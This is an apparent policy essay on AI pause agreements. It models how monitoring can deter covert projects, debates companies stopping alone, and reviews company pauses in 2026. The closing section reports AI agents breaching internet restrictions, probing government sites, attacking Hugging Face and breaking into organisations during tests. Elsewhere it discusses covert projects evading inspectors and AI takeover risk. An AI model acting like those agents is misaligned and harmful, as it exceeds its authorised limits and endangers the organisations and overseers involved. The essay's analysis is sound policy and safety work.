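In this model an agreement has to make cheating a bad bet without costing more than it is worth. Each country gets 2.5 units from a mutual pause, 3.2 if it cheats and escapes detection long enough, and 1 from a race, which is also what it gets if inspectors catch it in time. Let *m* be the average number of times a month that monitoring would detect an ongoing violation, and *w* the months available for a response. The chance of escaping detection is e^(−*mw*), so a country will comply if

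1 + 2.2e^(−*mw*) ≤ 2.5, or *m* ≥ 0.383/*w*.

Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27*m* for each country. Neither country will accept a cost greater than the 1.5 units it gains by avoiding a race, so *m* can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only while *w* is at least 6.89 months.

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Detections a month needed to deter it | Affordable at 0.056? |
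|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | No |

The agreement passes the test until month 18.9. If governments needed two months to restart their programme after a discovery, it would pass only until month 10.9. Halving the cost of monitoring moves the date to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Requiring both countries to do the same safety research, and checking that they do it, makes cooperation more valuable and moves the date to month 25.5.

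Plan A's long pause would last five years. Gan models a three-year pause and gives no date for a five-year one. A longer schedule does not by itself help. In a variant with slower AI progress, extending the pause from three years to six left the last date at about month 19. Extending his main equation to month 60 gives a catch-up time of only about five weeks. An agreement could still pass the test then, but only if monitoring cost about a sixth of what he assumes.

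Gan says these dates are illustrations, because he chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring himself. In his model, a cheating country uses its whole national programme, which grows with its stock of chips. But under Plan A, inspectors would be watching nearly all of those chips, so a covert project would have only the ones it had managed to hide. If that hidden stock did not grow, the warning time would shorten mainly because algorithms improved. Gan's figures better fit the case where a government expels the inspectors and seizes its own data centres, which mutually assured compute destruction is meant to deter.

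The model's standard of success is also much lower than Yudkowsky would accept. At the start of the pause, the least monitoring that would deter a government with the model's payoffs would catch only 32 per cent of violations in time. A government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Cutting that chance to 5 per cent would take a detection rate of about 0.25 a month, over four times what the two countries would pay for. If one successful violation could kill everyone, deterring an average government is not enough.

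The threat to restart also fails to deter if a race would be so dangerous that a country would rather keep waiting, even after catching its rival cheating. This happens at first when Gan tries risks close to those in Plan A's scenario, under which a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. After about six months, safety research makes a race survivable enough for the threat to work, but the agreement passes the test only until month 10.4. The draft treaty avoids this problem by threatening the cheater's chips instead of a return to racing, though a threat to bomb a nuclear power's data centres has its own credibility problems.

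The time also shrinks if China matches the United States in compute. A follower six months behind the leader but with equal compute would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the American lead narrows, as 1a3orn thinks it might, waiting to negotiate could make an agreement harder to keep.

### Estimates of hidden success and collapse

The AI Futures Project has published separate supplements on covert projects and on how its deal might decline. One of Plan A's authors estimated a chance of around 10 per cent that a covert project would reach AI better than the top human experts before 2040 without being detected, and a chance of more like 50 per cent that the deal would dissolve or seriously weaken by then.

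The first estimate rests mostly on how little computing power a cheater would have. In the scenario's covert-project branch, the cheater has chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s, a quarter of 1 per cent of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. At roughly 700 watts each, 500,000 H100s would draw 350 megawatts before cooling, though newer chips would need less. The scenario therefore places the site beneath a hydroelectric dam, where so much electricity use might go unnoticed. Spreading the work over many small sites would help to hide it but make the training more difficult. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest decentralised training run so far was about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale.

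The estimate also assumes that progress depends mainly on compute and that no new design will do the same work with far less. When a commenter asked about a system modelled more closely on the brain, the author replied that people have long looked for one without success, so such leaps must be rare. That is fair evidence about the past but weaker evidence about the 2030s, when millions of expert-level AIs would exist and some might be helping with research, even if monitoring made it hard for a covert project to use them.

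There is no record of past covert AI projects from which to calculate the share that inspectors catch. The 10 per cent comes from a model whose inputs are judgments, and the 50 per cent is a forecast about two governments over eleven years. In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) says the team still has "tons of uncertainty" about the future of AI and the best strategy. If the risk of collapse were the same every year, 50 per cent over eleven years would mean about 6 per cent a year and a 73 per cent chance of the deal surviving any given five years. The real risk would probably rise and fall with elections, crises and accusations of cheating. The two estimates also cannot simply be added together, because the discovery of a covert project could itself cause the collapse.

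A covert project that succeeded would not necessarily take over the world. If its AI needed robots and factories to gain power, other countries would probably notice them. One participant in the debate over Plan A argued that a project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage in a world full of expert-level AI, but might gain a great deal if everyone else had shut theirs down. Another thought Plan A more vulnerable than a shutdown, because a smarter AI would find plenty of robots and computers to exploit. Which of them is right depends on whether existing AIs could help resist a newcomer or would mainly give it tools.

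### What a trial could settle

Researchers could answer several of these questions by experiment, without a treaty. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends building a fully verifiable data centre and starting government research programmes on verification. Fist, Khan and colleagues make the same proposals in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, though they say they are not certain that slowing AI would do more good than harm. Supporters and opponents of a halt could therefore fund the same trial.

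In a trial of verification, one team could run a data centre with several thousand chips, serving real customers, and try to train a forbidden model there. This team should have a large budget and permission to falsify records, alter equipment and smuggle out chips. A second team would inspect the site with only the access that a treaty would allow. The trial would measure how much the inspectors slowed the forbidden training, how soon they discovered it, what the monitoring cost and which secrets it exposed. Scher and Thiergart's hundredfold slowdown would be a reasonable pass mark.

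An assessment of verification should also count false alarms, which Gan's model leaves out. If each of 1,000 data centres produced one every ten years, inspectors would have to investigate about two a week. Each time, someone would have to decide whether a missing chip was a clerical error or the first sign of a covert project. Repeated mistakes could lead both governments to ignore a real warning.

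This would not test the search for undeclared chips. To test that, an independent group could hide a known number of chips from one factory's annual output, and auditors could then try to trace every chip the factory made that year. Plan A expects governments to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Out of 200 million, that would leave 3 million missing, six times as many as the covert project in the scenario has. If auditors found only 95 per cent, 10 million would be missing, and the estimate that a covert project had a 10 per cent chance of success would be hard to defend.

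The United States could do all this alone, but China would have little reason to trust the results or the equipment. A joint trial, in which each country's engineers tried to defeat the other's devices, would be more convincing. But both governments would have to admit foreign inspectors to at least one working data centre, which neither has done.

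## Whether one company or country should stop alone

Until governments can inspect each other's data centres, a company or country that stops building more capable AI cannot know whether its rivals will stop too. In the autumn of 2026, people who all favour a global pause argued over whether stopping alone would be wise. Scott Alexander started the argument with *Against SURA*, his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". He thinks the strategy has become something like a consensus among rationalists and effective altruists. That seems hard to reconcile with his conclusion in *Every Debate On Pausing AI* that almost nobody wants a unilateral stop. In a long reply, Mowshowitz says that no such consensus exists and that few people hold the full version of the view.

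### Alexander's case against stopping alone

Alexander, whom Mowshowitz quotes, defines SURA as three demands. Companies that take alignment seriously must stop even if they expect others to keep racing. Their employees should quit, whether they work on capabilities or alignment, even if they think their employer is better than its competitors. A country that takes alignment seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if it expects another country, such as China, to continue. Alexander complains that this leaves no plan if the race goes on.

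Alexander's Plan A is any attempt at a global pause, which includes both Plan A and Plan S in the AI Futures Project's lettering. His Plan C is whatever people do if no pause comes. A treaty needs public concern, informed politicians and working verification, while Plan C needs companies whose leaders and staff care about alignment. Alexander would prefer a treaty but thinks it probably won't happen, so in many of the futures where humanity survives, a careful company was ahead at the critical moment. If the careful people have all left, a careless company will be ahead. He wants to campaign for a treaty without giving up what Plan C needs, and he thinks that telling people to stop alone makes even a treaty less likely.

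In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes the fallback in four steps. The careful companies first widen their lead over the others as much as they can. When AI is on the verge of becoming dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause. They then put all their effort into making one AI safe, and release it at the last moment before the careless companies catch up.

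Alexander expects that if alignment succeeds, it will be through a series of ordinary fixes that hold long enough for AIs to take over the research. He puts the overall chance of doom at 25 per cent. In an exchange with Oliver Habryka, he gave a really good version of the fallback a better than 90 per cent chance of working, because he thought its risk should be a little less than half his overall figure. That arithmetic gives about 88 per cent. Either figure is for an unusually well-run race, in a much better world than he expects, so his odds for the race now under way must be lower.

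### Whether a short lead would be enough

Habryka called it "extremely wild" to think that anyone would solve alignment with an expected lead of 6 to 12 months. He also objected that a small group of friends would be making this bet for everybody else.

Even a six-month lead may be an overestimate. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) infers from Anthropic's behaviour that it plans to race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. It would then complete the intelligence explosion and gamble on a "pivotal act", a decisive intervention meant to remove the danger for good. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #195*, OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra equalled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities in November. This suggests that CA23 may be right.

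The lead over Chinese companies is longer. A commenter on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026) noted that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released on October 23, scored 162 on the same index. An American model had first passed that score on April 23. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google paused together, they would therefore have about six months to work on alignment. If Anthropic paused alone, it might have a few weeks. So the fallback also depends on an agreement, though between companies instead of governments, and that agreement would have to hold when each company had the most to gain by breaking it.

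CA23 gives three reasons to want Anthropic near the front: its models behave better than OpenAI's, its commercial success gives it influence over policy, and it has probably led competitors to improve some of their safety practices. Shapira (2026), in *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*, lists an article by Sarah Heck, the company's head of public policy, called "You can't do safety from second place". A company in second place can still publish alignment research for the leader to use, as Grace's model of the race assumed, but it would have less influence over policy. These are therefore reasons for Anthropic to avoid a stop long enough to make it irrelevant, but they hardly count against a stop of a few weeks.

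Mowshowitz is less sure than Habryka that the fallback would fail. He agrees with Alexander that a treaty is unlikely and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he doubts today's companies would competently carry out even a sound alignment plan, and fears people would have no good plan for what to do with aligned superintelligence. He also rejects Alexander's suggestion that models inherit virtue by learning to imitate people. If that were true, he says, a model trained only to predict text would be virtuous until developers corrupted it by rewarding it for completing tasks.

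### Whether building it is wrong in itself

Mowshowitz argues that people need a very good reason to keep helping to build something that might kill everyone, and he doesn't think it is enough that someone else would build it otherwise. He isn't a deontologist (someone who believes certain acts are wrong whatever their results), but he thinks racing to superintelligence looks evil by that standard. He allows that somebody might weigh the harms and benefits and do it anyway, as long as they didn't pretend it was innocent. Alexander had compared this to using frontier AI, but Mowshowitz replies that one customer's effect on an AI company's business is nothing like building the technology.

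Buterin objects that any company could justify racing in the same way. He admires Alexander's older essays, which urged people to use "asymmetric" weapons, such as reasoned argument, that work better for whoever is right, instead of violence, which works equally well for both sides. Buterin thinks the fallback breaks this rule, since every developer can believe that "we are the good guys" and must get there first. He sees little practical difference between Alexander's careful version and the openly nationalist case for American AI supremacy.

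Buterin asks what would happen if everyone followed the same rule, while Alexander asks what one company should do when the others don't. If every company that distrusted its rivals sped up, they would create the race they all feared, which they could avoid by all stopping. But a company that stops by itself gets only the result Alexander describes. Buterin's argument is therefore a good reason to want companies to agree on restraint, but a weaker reason for one of them to stop first without conditions.

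### Stopping first, with the option to resume

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) proposes conditions for one company to pause alone. The company announces that it has stopped all its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments too, and moves the staff to alignment and products. If other companies do not pause in response, it resumes training. The company can define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with rivals. It can also offer to adapt the terms later so that others can join.

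A short pause answers much of Alexander's objection, because the careful employees stay at the company and it keeps most of its lead. Irving says Alexander admits, deep in his post, that he is arguing against a weaker version.

Alexander might prefer companies to promise to pause only if others do. Irving thinks this promise is not necessarily easier to get, because a company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies rarely do. Irving's own proposal has a similar difficulty, because someone must decide when the rivals have failed to respond. Announcing a deadline at the start would remove some of the ambiguity.

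### How the answer depends on two estimates

The earlier post *Plan 1 and Plan 2* similarly distinguishes seeking international coordination from trying to make the race go well. People who expect a race to end in catastrophe tend to work on the first, while people who think modest safety efforts would probably suffice tend to work on the second.

Let *q* be the chance of a treaty if the careful companies keep going, *a* the chance that alignment succeeds without one, and *s* the chance of survival with one. If the companies keep going, the overall chance of survival is *qs* + (1 − *q*)*a*. Suppose that stopping raises the chance of a treaty by *d* but cuts *a* by a fifth, because less careful companies take the lead. Stopping then improves the odds if

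*d* > 0.2*a*(1 − *q*) / (*s* − 0.8*a*).

The table sets *s* at 85 per cent, from Kokotajlo's 15 per cent risk of catastrophe under Plan A.

| Chance that alignment succeeds without a treaty | Rise needed if a treaty has a 10% chance | Rise needed if a treaty has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 54 points | 30 points |
| 50% | 20 points | 11 points |
| 25% | 7 points | 4 points |
| 10% | 2 points | 1 point |

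To justify stopping, someone about as hopeful as Alexander about success without a treaty would have to believe that stopping could raise the chance of a treaty from 10 to 64 per cent, which no company could expect to achieve. If they put the chance of success without a treaty at only 10 per cent, they would need to believe that stopping would raise the chance of a treaty from 10 to about 12 per cent. Stopping is also easier to justify when a treaty is more likely to begin with, because people are less likely to have to succeed without one, which stopping makes harder.

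The one-fifth cut is an illustration, and Irving's version should do less damage. If it cut the chance of successful alignment by a twentieth, someone who put that chance at 50 per cent and the chance of a treaty at 10 per cent would need the chance of a treaty to rise by 6 points instead of 20. But if Alexander is right that stopping alone makes a treaty less likely, stopping alone lowers the chance of survival on all the estimates in the table. Mowshowitz expects it would make a treaty more likely in practice, and thinks moderate versions might even help the fallback.

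Alexander gives a really good fallback over 90 per cent, which is higher than the 85 per cent that Kokotajlo's estimate implies for Plan A. If both figures were right, a treaty would be slightly worse than a well-run race. Alexander still ranks a treaty first, so he must either expect it to be safer than Kokotajlo does or expect the real fallback to be much worse than its best version.

In November METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published a report on how fast AI is accelerating AI research. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #194* that Kokotajlo then moved the intelligence explosion in his baseline scenario to 2027, and that Christiano warned of a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". Less time makes a treaty less likely, which supports Alexander's case, but it also gives researchers less time to solve alignment, which supports his critics. Someone who lowered their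 estimate of the chance of a treaty from 50 to 10 per cent, and of alignment without one from 50 to 25 per cent, would need a rise of 7 points to justify stopping, instead of 11.

People who think it is simply wrong to build such a system would not use this calculation to decide. For everyone else, much of the dispute is about how to divide effort, and it may be narrower than online arguments suggest. For *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) exchanged statements privately and revised them until both were ready to publish. By then, they had persuaded each other on many points.

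### Resignation as protest

Mowshowitz considers it obvious that people who leave the major AI companies and raise the alarm help to rouse the public. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic with a warning in September 2026, later pledged to donate his equity. In *AI #189* that October, Mowshowitz described a "preference cascade", in which people who have kept an opinion to themselves voice it once others do. His examples included David Robinson's resignation and a day of testimony about AI in New York City. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, a writer who had worked at Britain's AI Security Institute, told Shapira that she had left to speak freely.

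It is hard to say how much the resignations achieved. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, so people already had reason to worry before Coxon resigned. Staff had also shown that they could raise the alarm without leaving. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that the July letter asking for tools to pace AI had 1,224 signatures from employees of frontier companies when it appeared, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

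The effect of a resignation depends on the job. Someone who makes models more capable slows the company a little by leaving, while someone who works on alignment takes away part of what the fallback needs. Under SURA, as Alexander defines it, both should quit, but a campaign could ask only the first group to. Staying doesn't guarantee any influence either. In October, OpenAI fired three of its safety employees.

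One resignation changes the chances of a treaty and of successful alignment only slightly, so whether it helps depends on the ratio between the two effects. If a treaty has a 10 per cent chance, someone who puts alignment's chances without one at 75 per cent would need the resignation to add about nine percentage points to the treaty's chances for every point it takes from alignment's. Someone who puts alignment's chances at 25 per cent would need it to add only a point and a half.

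### One country alone

SURA's demand that countries stop alone has less support. Yudkowsky and Soares reject it because a country that stopped would only fall behind. Habryka's answer is that a country should be willing to risk war to stop a foreign laboratory from building superintelligence. Alexander replies that such willingness would matter only in the small fraction of cases where the American government takes alignment very seriously and China does not. If those cases are so rare, the demand that countries stop alone, which Alexander opposes, is also mostly hypothetical.

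A short national slowdown is more practical. Abu Baker argues that the United States could slow down for about a month without losing its lead over China, and that at first only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have to agree. If the American companies stopped completely for two months and China kept its pace, they would lose a third of a six-month lead. Slowing down could give governments some time to negotiate, but the United States could not keep it up for years unless China joined.

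### What happened when companies held back in 2026

The companies' written policies became less demanding before any of them paused, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's made restraint depend on what rivals did. OpenAI said in 2025 that it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections (Rodriguez, *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, 2026). In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026).

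The government imposed the first stop of the year in June, when it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's as well, according to Parekh (2026) in *'All Together Now' in AI*. This kept the models from customers but did not stop Anthropic from training new ones.

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused, for two weeks, some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). It began releasing Astra six days later. Rodriguez notes that the safety testers had told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe. After its models broke into real organisations during tests, Anthropic stopped its outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment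 and security efforts* (2026). A company can therefore pause without a binding pledge. But SpaceXAI released a new Grok model in August, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, so customers saw little sign of a slowdown.

OpenAI's second pause was broader. After an agent got past the internet restrictions in a training run on September 20, the company said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that training would resume only when OpenAI was confident in its additional safeguards. Days later, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

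OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models after it announced its pause. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5 in early October and Fable 5.2 in November. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out between the two, and Google released two new models, Hydrogen and Neon. But by the time Anthropic went public in November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, so it must have lifted at least part of the pause less than two months after announcing it. Mowshowitz reports that the new Astra was level with Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index and three points behind it on Artificial Analysis's index. OpenAI might have been ahead if it had not paused, but it clearly remained competitive.

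Since then the companies have taken a few further steps on their own, though none of them slows development by itself. OpenAI has let in outside evaluators, in at least some form, and proposed tracking progress by how well its base models predict text. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, Amodei's second essay sets out five things that AI legislation should include and lists measures Anthropic has already taken towards them.

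The pauses show that a leading company can stop some of its work for several weeks without losing its place. That weakens the case against a short pause. A year-long stop might be very different, since customers, investors and researchers would have much longer to leave. The pauses are also little evidence of whether rivals would follow, because OpenAI and Anthropic were each responding to their own incidents, and OpenAI made its return to training depend on its own safeguards. Irving's proposal would test this directly, because rivals would know that the pause would continue only if they joined.
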